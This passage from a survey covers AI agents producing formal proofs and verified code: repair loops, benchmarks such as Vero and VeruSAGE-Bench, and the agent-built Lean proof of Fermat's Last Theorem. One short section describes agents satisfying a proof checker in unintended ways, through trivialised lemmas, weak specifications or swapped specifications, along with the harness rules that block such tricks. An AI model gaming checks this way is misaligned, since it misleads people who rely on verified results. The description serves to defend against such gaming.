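| Model | Independent attempts | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 24.6% (32) | 40.2% (8) |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.7% (25,600) | 65.6% (362) |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B version | 70.8% (1,024) | 75.0% (307) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B version | 84.0% (64) | 84.9% (63) |

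The paper reports a larger gain for o3-mini, but its 3.3 percent baseline comes from a single attempt. General-purpose models of that generation often wrote outdated Lean syntax. o4-mini, a similar model, made most of its gain in the first round of repair, when the syntax rules and automatic tactics first took effect.

The way attempts are counted also favors APOLLO. The baselines' counts include every allowed attempt at each problem, even if the first one succeeded, while APOLLO stops once it has a proof, according to its pseudocode. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 83.3 percent of the problems with 32 attempts. If it then made up to 96 more attempts at only the unsolved problems, it would reach 84.9 percent with an average of at most 48 attempts per problem, fewer than APOLLO's 63. So there is no clear evidence that APOLLO helped the strongest prover.

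APOLLO did help the older provers. With the same correction, Goedel-Prover-SFT alone would still average at least 9,000 attempts, compared with 362 with APOLLO. Kimina-Prover alone would average between 320 and 400, and would still solve fewer problems than with APOLLO.

Even these gains come partly from the automatic tactics, which the baselines lacked. As with Cobblestone, the feedback identifies small goals that a solver can handle, and the solver does much of the proving.

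APOLLO's repaired proofs were on average at least twice as long as those the models completed alone, which suggests that APOLLO helps with harder problems. But if the model's initial outline uses the wrong strategy or leaves out an essential lemma, fixing individual blocks is unlikely to help.

### Organizing a long loop

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested different ways of running the repair loop on 423 specifications in Lean. For each specification, the model had to write a program and prove that the program met it.

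Yao first ran an older method that allowed five attempts at each task. After each failure, it started a new prompt containing the latest failed code and Lean's errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent of the tasks this way. Yao then let the model reason before answering, kept the whole conversation in the prompt, and added a tool for searching Mathlib. With this simple loop, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3 percent of the tasks within 10 calls to the model and 95.0 percent within 50.

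At 10 calls, GPT-5.4 spent most of its calls searching for lemmas and submitted only about 3.5 solutions to Lean per task, so more frequent checking does not explain the improvement. Because Yao made all three changes at once, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

The hardest tasks were 62 specifications for arithmetic on very large numbers. The plain loop solved 20 of them in the first 20 calls and another 22 in the next 10. Yao suggests that the agent may keep using an early strategy, and that progress speeds up once it tries another.

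Tree search is a possible remedy for anchoring. In Yao's version, a parent agent sends out subagents with different advice, reads their reports and decides which line of work to continue. At first, new subagents inherited an unfinished proof but not the searches and failed attempts behind it. This design solved only 67.8 percent of all tasks within 50 calls. The subagents kept repeating lemma searches, making 11.5 per submitted solution, compared with 5.3 in the plain loop. The success rate rose to 88.2 percent after Yao let subagents inherit the full conversation and also changed how they branched.

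The next table compares this final version with the plain loop on the large-number tasks. The average number of tokens per task is in brackets and excludes repeated readings of the same text.

| Calls to the model | Plain loop | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% (46,000) | 22.6% (38,000) |
| 20 | 32.3% (94,000) | 35.5% (72,000) |
| 30 | 67.7% (123,000) | 51.6% (101,000) |
| 40 | 83.9% (135,000) | 64.5% (123,000) |
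| 50 | 87.1% (139,000) | 72.6% (141,000) |

Yao concludes that tree search saves tokens on problems of intermediate difficulty, while the plain loop is better for the hardest ones, which need a long, uninterrupted effort. The results on the large-number tasks fit this conclusion, since tree search solved the easier ones sooner and the plain loop overtook it at about 120,000 tokens per task. The results on 189 tasks of middling difficulty fit it less well. Tree search solved 87.8 percent of them, while the plain loop solved 96.3 percent with slightly fewer tokens.

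A longer loop also helps little when the model is too weak for the task. GPT-5.4-mini solved 8 of the large-number tasks within 10 calls and 11 within 50, while its token use rose from 40,000 to 207,000 per task.

Yao's agents did better when they kept their history, whereas Gupta and colleagues' model did better without it. This may be because the histories contained different things. Gupta and colleagues' model had no search tool, so its history was mainly its own earlier proofs and their errors. Yao's agents also had the results of their lemma searches, which they could reuse. GPT-5.4 may also handle long prompts better than a model with 8 billion parameters.

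A loop also has to distinguish a bad plan from a good plan with faulty code. *LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) divides the work between a planner, which writes a strategy in words, and a builder, which turns it into Lean. When a proof fails, the builder receives its previous code and the error and can try again with the same strategy. If the strategy seems to be at fault, the planner revises it based on the builder's failures.

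LAMP proved 87 of 90 theorems from combinatorics on words, the study of sequences of symbols, which is missing from Mathlib. A language model without the system around it proved 53. Merging the planner and builder reduced the number proved by 11, or about 12 percentage points, as did removing the tools. LAMP also puts the source code of a purpose-built library into both agents' prompts, so the gain of 34 theorems combines the effect of the repair loop with that of knowledge the baseline may have lacked.

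### Line numbers, goals and counterexamples

The Isabelle agent built by Xu and colleagues identifies each goal and error by its position in a proof tree instead of by line number. In one example, the agent proves that inserting a number into a search tree adds that number to the tree's contents and changes nothing else. It applies induction as step 1, and the reply shows two new goals. Goal 1.1 concerns the empty tree, and goal 1.2 concerns a tree with two branches and includes the induction hypotheses. The agent can continue by filling the empty slot under either goal. Extending the proof of one goal does not renumber the other, as it could if goals were identified by line number.

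Part of the tree-based agent's saving over Amazon's Isabelle agent came from describing the proof state in fewer tokens. On software problems that both agents solved with GPT-5.5, reading source code and proof states took up 63 percent of input tokens for Amazon's agent and 34 percent for the tree-based agent. The tree-based agent also solved 46 of 50 problems, compared with 19 for Amazon's. However, Xu and colleagues say that no clean experiment can separate the effect of the tree from that of the agent's different proof language.

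Counterexamples provide information that a kernel's verdict does not. In the theory section's example of a dead end, a counterexample tool could immediately reject the false goal 7 < 5. Isabelle has two such tools: QuickCheck, which tests a goal on random values, and Nitpick, which looks for a small finite model in which the goal is false.

He and colleagues used both in their search for seL4 proofs, discarding any proof state that had a counterexample. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, their model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44 percent of these led to duplicate states, and counterexamples eliminated 52 percent of the rest, leaving around 2,250 to explore.

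Yet the paper reports that counterexample detection did not directly increase the overall success rate. This may be mainly because false goals were uncommon. The system found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, but 11.1 in searches that had any. This implies that only about 12 percent of searches had any, and the tools could not have saved effort in the rest.

The system also responds to some errors with fixed rules, without asking the model again. If Isabelle reports that a lemma does not exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If a tactic does not apply, it tries other common tactics with the same lemmas. These rules led to proofs of 19 of the 77 theorems for which the model had proposed no valid step.

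### Open problems

Open problems are a demanding test for a repair loop because they have no known proof that a model could have memorized. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a proof-search agent in a study led by Google DeepMind resolved nine of 353 formalized questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The study, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, also produced formal statements of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The OEIS Open benchmark now uses these statements to test language models.

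Formal checking suits open problems because a checker can verify a proof even when the answer isn't known in advance. Most open questions require a general proof, not a simple object that a program could test, such as a number with some special property. An agent can also resolve a false conjecture by proving its negation. But without an existing solution to compare with the result, a mistake in the formal statement is harder to notice.

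Long loops can be expensive. Xu and colleagues cite average costs of $12.60 per problem for one agent across several benchmarks and $68 for another on Putnam problems. A third agent, Archon, averaged $975 per research-level problem. They estimate that proving the roughly 70,000 goals in seL4 at $12.60 each would cost about $900,000.

### How repair loops fail

An error message may identify a problem without giving the model enough information to fix it. He et al. asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove a theorem from seL4 that human experts prove in three steps. Both models recognized the context but misused `wp`, a tactic made for this kind of verification, and cited lemmas that do not exist. Several rounds of error messages did not help, because the models kept misunderstanding what `wp` does. This is only one theorem, but it shows why documentation or worked examples may be more useful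 than another error message.

Nonexistent lemmas were also the most common problem in He and colleagues' own system. In its unsuccessful searches on one set of 241 theorems, about 61 percent of the 5.4 million errors Isabelle reported concerned lemmas, methods or constants that did not exist. Such an error message rules out one name but does not supply the right one, so checker feedback works best when combined with lemma retrieval. An agent without a good way to search the library may guess again.

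No repair loop can prove a false statement, and without a counterexample an agent could use up its whole budget trying. For 23 of those 241 theorems, the counterexample tools found that at least one goal reached in the search was false. He and colleagues think this was usually because the benchmark's developers had lost an essential assumption when they extracted the problem from seL4.

An agent can also satisfy the checker in an unintended way. When APOLLO turns part of a proof into a separate lemma, for instance, a number's type could change from real to integer, which might make the lemma trivial. To prevent this, APOLLO has Lean print the types explicitly. The programming benchmark that Yao used rejects solutions containing placeholders, new axioms or other known tricks. It also always inserts the model's work into the original specification, so an agent can't substitute an easier one.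 An agent can still exploit the original specification if it is weak.

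## Benchmarks on whole verified code bases

In a real software project, the proof of one function may depend on definitions and lemmas from many other files. Several benchmarks published since late 2025 therefore take their theorems from entire code bases. In July 2026, an agent called Aria proved all 4,864 lemmas that its developers gave it from existing projects, but in August the best agent tested on the Vero benchmark finished only 27 of 43 code bases. The results may differ because people had already divided Aria's work into lemmas, while the agents tested on Vero had to invent their own.

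### Aria: one lemma at a time

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested Aria mainly on Iris, a Rocq library for verifying programs whose threads share memory. Iris builds on separation logic, a logic for reasoning about separate regions of memory independently. Its proofs are difficult because they must cover every order in which the threads could act. They also use "ghost resources", which exist only in the proof and track how shared memory may change. According to Kan and colleagues, proving one lemma can take an expert hours or days.

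For each lemma, the researchers removed the proof but kept the statement, the surrounding definitions and the imported libraries. A driver program passed the lemma to Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.7. The agent could read the project's files but had no internet access and could not recover the old proofs from the project's history.

The agent writes a complete proof, and the harness checks it. The harness first blocks any edit that adds placeholders, axioms or imports. Rocq then runs the proof one step at a time. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error message and the goal still open at that point. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for example, the report might show that the agent had supplied P where the goal was Q. The harness also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds and checks that the agent has not deleted or altered the lemma it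 was asked to prove.

The agent can try up to 30 times in the same conversation, so it can see its earlier failures. It also continues the conversation for neighboring lemmas, which often need similar ideas, but starts a new conversation after six lemmas.

| Project | Lemmas, all proved | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 | 79% | 28 |
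| Rust libraries verified with Iris | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang (regular languages, in Rocq) | 318 | 76% | 6 |
| iris-lean (part of Iris, in Lean) | 72 | 90% | 1 |

Aria proved 884 of the Iris lemmas in the repair loop, after its first attempt at each had failed. Kan and colleagues did not test whether fresh attempts without the error messages would have done as well.

### Does a prover need a fixed strategy?

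Kan and colleagues argue that a capable agent needs no fixed proof strategy. Earlier provers fixed some decisions in advance. Rango, for example, always retrieves lemmas and proofs before predicting a tactic, and Cobblestone splits up failed proofs by a set procedure. Aria lets the agent make these decisions separately for each lemma after reading the relevant files. Because the kernel checks every proof, a bad decision only wastes computation. In the logs, the agent often looked for a similar lemma in the project and adapted its proof. It also chose when to split a goal, search for a definition or abandon an approach.

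Aria's perfect score shows that Opus 4.7 did not need a fixed strategy for these lemmas. Kan and colleagues also call such strategies limiting, but their experiments do not test this. They point out that earlier provers proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas. But those provers also used much weaker models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the strategy from that of the model.

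Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, which has 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with Verus, including operating systems and storage systems. They ran the same models with a general coding agent and with a custom agent for Verus. The custom agent's planner chooses among more than 16 specialized actions, such as induction or case analysis.

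| Model | Custom agent | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 81% |

The custom agent improved the results of the two weaker models but worsened those of the two stronger ones. Part of the difference comes from the custom agent's limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes, since the general agent could decide when to stop. On one task, Sonnet 4.5 found a correct proof with the custom agent, but only after time had run out. With the general agent, it solved the same task in two and a half minutes by making one large change instead of many small ones. For strong models, these results support Kan and colleagues' argument, but a fixed strategy can still be useful for weaker, cheaper ones.

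### Vero: a whole repository in 90 minutes

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapts 43 repositories for Lean. Thirteen came from projects already verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, and 30 from Python. Together they have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. In a simple bank example, the specification is that a new account has a balance of zero.

In the benchmark's code-and-proof mode, the agent writes the functions and proves that they meet their specifications. In proof-only mode, it receives working code and writes only the proofs. In both modes, it can run Lean any number of times but has 90 minutes for the whole repository. Ye and colleagues corrected faulty specifications before the evaluation, and their grader rejects attempts to cheat.

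The next table shows how many repositories each agent finished, with the share of all specifications it proved in brackets.

| Model | Code-and-proof | Proof-only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 (87.3%) | 25 (85.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 (59.5%) | 10 (72.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 (65.0%) | 6 (60.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 (47.0%) | 2 (45.7%) |

A repository counts as finished only if the agent proves every specification, and the average repository has 63. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 87.3 percent chance of proving each one, it would finish a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. It finished 27 because its failures were concentrated in a few repositories. Of the 343 specifications it failed to prove in code-and-proof mode, 176 were in three repositories where it proved none.

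Aria's score counts lemmas, so its 100 percent is more comparable with GPT-5.5's 87.3 percent than with 27 out of 43. The gap is still large, especially for Opus 4.8, a later version of the model Aria used.

GPT-5.5 finished two more repositories when it wrote the code itself, so having to write the code does not explain the gap. It did better partly because it could choose code that was easy to verify. For example, the munkres repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its original code uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but hard to reason about, and every agent proved the same 12 of the 19 specifications. In code-and-proof mode, Opus 4.8 and both versions of GPT-5.5 instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment, and proved all 19. These programs would be far too slow for practical use, but the specifications set no speed requirement.

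The task was harder for Opus 4.8 when it also had to write the code. In a repository for Huffman coding, a method of data compression, it proved 116 of 127 specifications in proof-only mode. In code-and-proof mode, it left three functions empty, so the project did not compile and the model scored zero.

### Helper lemmas in Vero

Across all agents and both modes, 82 runs finished a repository. In 80 of them, at least one helper lemma served two or more specifications, and in 65, at least one served five or more. Helper lemmas typically made up almost three-quarters of the proof text.

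The largest of these proofs is for deposit_sc, a contract that records deposits in a Merkle tree, which summarizes a long list in a single value called the root. GPT-5.5 wrote 99 helper lemmas for the contract's 79 specifications. One specification is that two trees with the same height and entries have the same root. Its proof is two lines long because it calls a helper lemma that GPT-5.5 proved by a 94-line induction.

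Sometimes the agent had to find a stronger statement before it could use induction. Another specification in deposit_sc requires the contract to handle a batch of deposits correctly when it processes them one at a time. A direct induction fails because each step also relies on the previous state being valid and on several of its properties staying the same. GPT-5.5 succeeded by proving five facts together, much as the double-reversal proof needed a more general lemma.

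Agents did worse on specifications that needed long chains of lemmas. Ye and colleagues measured chain depth in repositories that GPT-5.5 had finished in proof-only mode. A specification has depth two, for example, if its proof uses a helper lemma that depends on another. They then checked how the other seven combinations of agent and mode did on the same specifications. In code-and-proof mode, the pass rate fell from 83.9 percent for specifications that needed no helper lemma to 50.6 percent for those at depth four or more. In proof-only mode, it fell from 80.1 to 39.1 percent.

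This evidence does not show that a lack of lemmas caused the failures. Specifications that need long chains may also be harder in other ways, and another proof of the same specification might have a shorter chain. The 80 out of 82 figure covers only successful runs, so it does not show that failed runs shared fewer lemmas.

In the repository piggybank, which verifies a contract for saving money, all eight combinations of agent and mode proved the same 17 specifications and failed the same six. The 17 concern single calls to the contract. One example is the rule that only the owner can break open the bank. The other six concern every state the contract can reach or every sequence of events that can lead there. Proving these requires an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves, and none of the agents found a suitable one.

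An agent can also create unnecessary work for itself. In galoistools, a repository for polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function in the specifications and then needed a lemma showing that the two matched. It left attempts at this lemma in 16 separate files. The lemma would have been trivial if Opus 4.8 had changed its function to match the other exactly, but it never did, and it proved only 17 of the 48 specifications.

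### Removing lemmas that people wrote

Two benchmarks test more directly how much agents benefit from lemmas that people have already stated. In VeruSAGE-Bench, the human proofs of 460 tasks use helper lemmas. The normal version of these tasks gives the agent the lemmas' statements, which it can use without proving them. Yang and colleagues also made a version that omits the lemmas.

In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 theorems from Lean repositories. The model received the statements of lemmas from other files in both conditions. In one condition, it also received the earlier lemmas from the theorem's own file.

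| Benchmark and model | With the human-written lemmas | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 87% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 57% |
| VeriSoftBench, Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 41% |

All three models did worse without the lemmas, though Opus 4.5 dropped only slightly. The figures for individual projects imply that nearly all of its net drop came from Anvil Controller, which verifies software for managing clusters of computers and whose human-written proofs rely on long chains of lemmas. Opus 4.5 proved 83 percent of the project's tasks in the normal version, but only 41 percent of the 58 tasks with the lemmas removed. As in Vero, the agent had most trouble where the chains were long.

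In other projects, Opus 4.5 usually succeeded without the lemmas but needed more time and money. The paper reports that its average cost per task rose from about $14 to $52. The $14 average covers all 849 tasks, including those that never had helper lemmas. Weighted to match the mix of projects in the 460 tasks, it becomes about $15, so the cost still more than tripled. With the same weighting, the average time rose from 16 to 31 minutes.

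Without the human-written lemmas, the agent in these experiments has to both think of useful statements and prove them. Giving the agent the statements without their proofs would show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right lemmas. Aria's task was closer to this, because it had to prove Iris's lemmas as well as use them, although it could work on them one at a time.

In another test, Yang and colleagues used 17 functions from the Atmosphere operating system. The human-written proof for each function still assumed one or two facts without proving them. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the proofs when it started from the human draft and 6 when it started from scratch. A draft contains finished steps as well as a plan, so the difference again reflects more than the value of dividing up the work.

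Aria's results in iris-lean suggest that smaller lemmas are easier for an agent. The three Lean files divide their material into 72 lemmas, while the corresponding Rocq files have 49. Aria proved 90 percent of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt and 76 percent of the Rocq ones. It took 97 seconds per lemma in Lean and 149 in Rocq, but both sets took roughly two hours in total, so the finer division saved little work overall. The change of proof assistant may account for some of the difference between the two sets.

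Useful lemmas do not have to come from people, as VeriBase's results on VeriSoftBench showed. But even lemmas from the same project do not guarantee success. On all 500 VeriSoftBench theorems, Gemini 3 Pro proved 34.8 percent when given as much of the repository as would fit in its prompt, and 41.0 percent when given only the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof needed. Xin and colleagues conclude that finding the right lemmas is not the only obstacle. However, the selection left out lemmas from the theorem's own file, so the model lacked some that the human author had used.

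### Could the models have memorized the proofs?

Iris has been public for years, so its proofs may have been in Opus 4.7's training data. Kan and colleagues say that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, but they do not measure by how much. A model could also reproduce the idea behind a proof without copying its text. The iris-lean test reduces this risk because nobody had yet proved the 72 lemmas in Lean, but it does not remove the risk because Rocq proofs of the corresponding material were public.

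VeruSAGE-Bench provides stronger evidence that models can do well without having seen the proofs. Yang and colleagues got early access to Atmosphere's code, which became public only after the models they tested had been trained. Opus 4.5 solved 93 percent of the Atmosphere tasks and 94 percent of the benchmark as a whole, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 83 percent and 81 percent. Sonnet 4.5 also completed proofs for 23 of 25 Atmosphere functions that its developers had not finished verifying.

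Memorized proofs do not seem to have helped agents much in Vero either. None of its specifications had a public proof in Lean, but the repositories adapted from verified projects had public proofs in other languages. GPT-5.5 finished 7 of these 13 repositories and 20 of the 30 from Python, which had no proofs to memorize. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups may differ in difficulty.

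In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AutoRocq, a proof agent that uses GPT-4.1. It proved 48.0 percent of 1,717 lemmas from public Rocq projects, but only 30.9 percent of 641 lemmas that a tool had generated from C programs. The generated lemmas had no public proofs for the model to remember, which may explain the lower rate, but they were also more complicated. Almost half had more than 100 terms, compared with less than 1 percent of the lemmas that people had written.

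Tu and colleagues then tried AutoRocq on 60 lemmas about functions in the Linux kernel, such as copying a block of memory or converting text to numbers. It proved 12, or 18 when it could also call CoqHammer's automatic solvers. Some of these lemmas have hundreds of terms, so they can be hard to prove even when an agent is given one at a time. GPT-4.1 is far weaker than the models used in Aria and Vero, and nobody has shown what a newer model would score on the same lemmas.

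AutoRocq depended heavily on existing lemmas in Rocq's libraries. On a sample of 70 lemmas from C programs, it proved 31 with all its tools, 27 without error feedback, and 21 when it could not search for lemmas and definitions.

### Differences in time and models

Aria had much more time than the agents in Vero. It spent an average of 321 seconds of model time on each Iris lemma, whereas Vero's limit averages 86 seconds per specification, including any time spent writing code and inventing lemmas. Aria's hardest Iris lemma took 4.7 hours and one reglang lemma took 5.8 hours, each more than three times Vero's limit for a whole repository.

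The time limit probably explains much of Opus 4.8's low score in Vero. It was still writing proofs when its time ran out, and it had not attempted most of the specifications it failed. Aria's driver program avoids this problem by choosing the next lemma and tracking those that remain. In Vero, the agent has to divide its own time among dozens of specifications.

Lack of time explains less of GPT-5.5's remaining failures. In code-and-proof mode, it finished 25 repositories in the first 45 minutes and only two more in the next 45. A much longer time limit might still help. In an earlier round of testing, it failed to prove seven deposit_sc specifications that all depended on one missing lemma. It later found a way to prove all seven, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it had failed earlier because of limited time and organization, not a lack of ability.

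A stronger model probably doesn't explain Aria's better results, since Opus 4.8 is a later version of Opus 4.7. But Aria's perfect score did depend on a strong model. Kan and colleagues gave 40 short Iris proofs to Kimi K2.6, an open model, which completed them all but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often failed on proofs of more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries. Ye and colleagues tested only models available by August 2026, and newer ones may finish more of Vero's repositories.

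The lack of ready-made lemmas and the shortage of time probably made each other worse in Vero. Removing the lemmas from VeruSAGE-Bench roughly doubled the time Opus 4.5 needed to find a proof, but it usually still found one because it had no fixed time limit. Vero allowed only 90 minutes for a repository, so the same extra work could leave many specifications unproved. More time would probably help with these, but may not be enough for specifications like the six in piggybank, where the agent first has to discover the right invariant.

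## Records of large AI-written formalizations

The repositories in Vero are small compared with some recent projects in mathematics. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by proving 29,511 theorems that had to fit together. The records of this and other large projects show that agents can build on one another's results at that scale, and include some measurements of how often agents copied or re-proved a lemma instead of sharing it.

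### How agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. If a solution existed, it could be used to construct an elliptic curve called the Frey curve. Wiles and Richard Taylor showed that this curve would have to correspond to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet implies that there would then be a modular form of a type that does not exist, so there can be no solution.

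Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the agents, all running a Claude model, divided up the work. They used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores a project as a graph. Each node, called a card, holds one theorem statement and its proof, once an agent has found one. An agent could split a hard card by stating smaller theorems and proving that together they imply it. Other agents then searched the graph for unproved cards that were ready to work on. When the last open card was proved on the eleventh day, the theorems that depended on it were complete within seconds, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem.

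Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and this caught several false statements early. On the last day, though, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone started on a proof.

People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic, the only mathematical guidance came from Tianyi Peng, a researcher there whose Columbia group built Prove2Me. He occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon.

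The agents relied on earlier human work. Their proof follows a published exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, uses Mathlib throughout, and includes 106 files adapted from two other Lean projects. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads one of these projects, which formalizes a more modern proof. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he notes that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formalization covered the smaller odd primes.

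The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in all, and fewer than 3 percent of them went unused. That percentage excludes failed proof attempts.

### What the agents shared and what they copied

Earlier results sometimes saved the agents a lot of work. They had estimated that one step in a part of the argument called the Langlands–Tunnell theorem would take weeks. An agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part in another form. The same day, a statement that an agent had expected to be fairly difficult followed in a few lines from two proved lemmas and a construction made that afternoon.

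A missing lemma could also change which proof an agent pursued. One agent found an elegant argument that counted the zeros of a function on a circle, but the project had no theorem for counting repeated zeros. The agent judged that proving one would take too much work and returned to its original plan.

These episodes come from a selection that Claude mostly made itself, so they do not show how common such savings were. Measurements of the finished code are more informative. Besides the 29,511 theorems on cards, the proof files contain about 533,000 helper lemmas. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the code with Buzzard's project, and the answer included these figures:

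- About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file.
- About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project.
- One basic lemma appears separately in more than 300 files.

How the project divided the work helps explain this. Agents could share a theorem that had its own card, but they proved each card in isolation, and a helper lemma belonged to the file where an agent wrote it. An agent that needed the same fact for another card had to copy it or prove it again.

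The duplication also shows that a large project on one subject offers far more opportunities to reuse lemmas than a set of unrelated problems. In the Fermat project, a single lemma could have served more than 300 files. When LEGO-Prover worked on competition problems, its models named only four lemmas in more than one proof. Copying a lemma may take an agent few tokens, but every copy adds code that Lean has to compile and someone has to maintain.

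Anthropic did not report in either account how many later proofs used each card. Every card in the final proof contributed to the main theorem, so each was used at least once, but the number used in two or more proofs is unknown.

### How Prove2Me lets agents build on unfinished work

The simplest way to divide a large proof is to put placeholders in a shared set of files and ask agents to fill them in. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prove2Me* that this works badly for large projects because Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed one, and agents editing the same files interfere with one another.

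Prove2Me avoids both problems by storing statements separately from their proofs and never letting anyone edit a published statement. A proof can use a theorem that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and their main example is Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. An n-dimensional hypercube has 2^n corners. The theorem states that among any 2^(n−1) + 1 of them, at least one is joined by edges to √n or more of the others. The proof-sketch relies mainly on three lemmas:

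1. A certain matrix that describes the hypercube's edges has 2^(n−1) eigenvalues equal to √n, and the rest equal −√n.
2. If only m rows and the matching columns of this matrix are kept, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (2^n − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
3. The largest number of edges at any chosen corner is at least the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix.

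For m = 2^(n−1) + 1, the position in lemma 2 is 2^(n−1), and the eigenvalue there is √n by lemma 1. So the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and the theorem follows by lemma 3.

An agent can submit this argument before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each lemma then becomes a separate problem that an agent can work on without compiling the main theorem. Once agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

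Prove2Me also accepts disproofs, because a valid proof-sketch can rely on a false lemma. During the Sensitivity Conjecture project, one agent's proof-sketch relied on a lemma that a second agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition to the lemma, and the corrected version completed that part of the proof.

Proved theorems go into a shared collection called Formalpedia, which later projects can use. Agents must describe each theorem in ordinary language so that others can search for it, and they are instructed to search before adding a new one. Contributors earn credit when other proofs use their statements. The person in charge of a project can also set the formal statements of its main steps in advance, to stop agents from writing incompatible versions of the same lemma.

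### Did the platform make the difference?

Anthropic gives Prove2Me much of the credit for the Fermat proof. In earlier attempts without it, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, though those attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the final proof's lines, not counting automatically generated ones. But the before-and-after comparison covers only one project, and the agents' other software may also have changed.

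*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents again proved the theorem, this time without the platform. They used ordinary programming tools and a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
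| Coordination | Prove2Me, with some human direction | Database and file-sharing tools, with one lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team also had a head start. Anthropic gave it the main theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the definitions they needed, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. Choosing good intermediate statements is a large part of the work, as the results on verified code bases suggested. The second run therefore shows that a newer model with a good outline can do without Prove2Me, but it doesn't show whether the platform was essential in August.

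Duplication cannot explain most of the difference in length between the two proofs. About 2.5 million lines of the first proof were automatically generated, and about a fifth of the lines were exact copies. Removing both would still leave roughly 8 million lines, four times as many as the second proof has.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me, using two consumer subscriptions, took 13 days to formalize a textbook on bandit algorithms in 151,000 lines. A centrally organized system had earlier used 30,000 agents to formalize a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines. The Prove2Me agents used newer models and worked on a different book, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the platform's effect from the models' effect with their data. Separating the two would require giving the same model the same book with and without the platform.

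Records like these show that a project is feasible, because anyone with enough computing power can check the result, but they do not show how often such projects succeed. Chen and colleagues' table lists only completed projects, and companies have little reason to announce formalizations they abandoned. Anthropic does report some failures. When it ran 100 agents on one shared machine, for instance, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

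### One-off proofs and reusable libraries

Liehr and colleagues wrote their November 2026 guide for mathematicians who want to verify their own papers with one-off Lean proofs. For that purpose, they consider code quality much less important than making sure that the theorem Lean accepts is the intended one. They consider code quality paramount when building a reusable library. Their basic prompts are for papers of under 150 pages that need no earlier results outside Mathlib.

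Cleaning up AI-generated proof code can be more trouble than starting again. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing in higher dimensions that a group of mathematicians was already formalizing. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the group tried to clean up the generated code for the eight-dimensional case, but eventually threw it away and wrote their own with a lot of help from AI.

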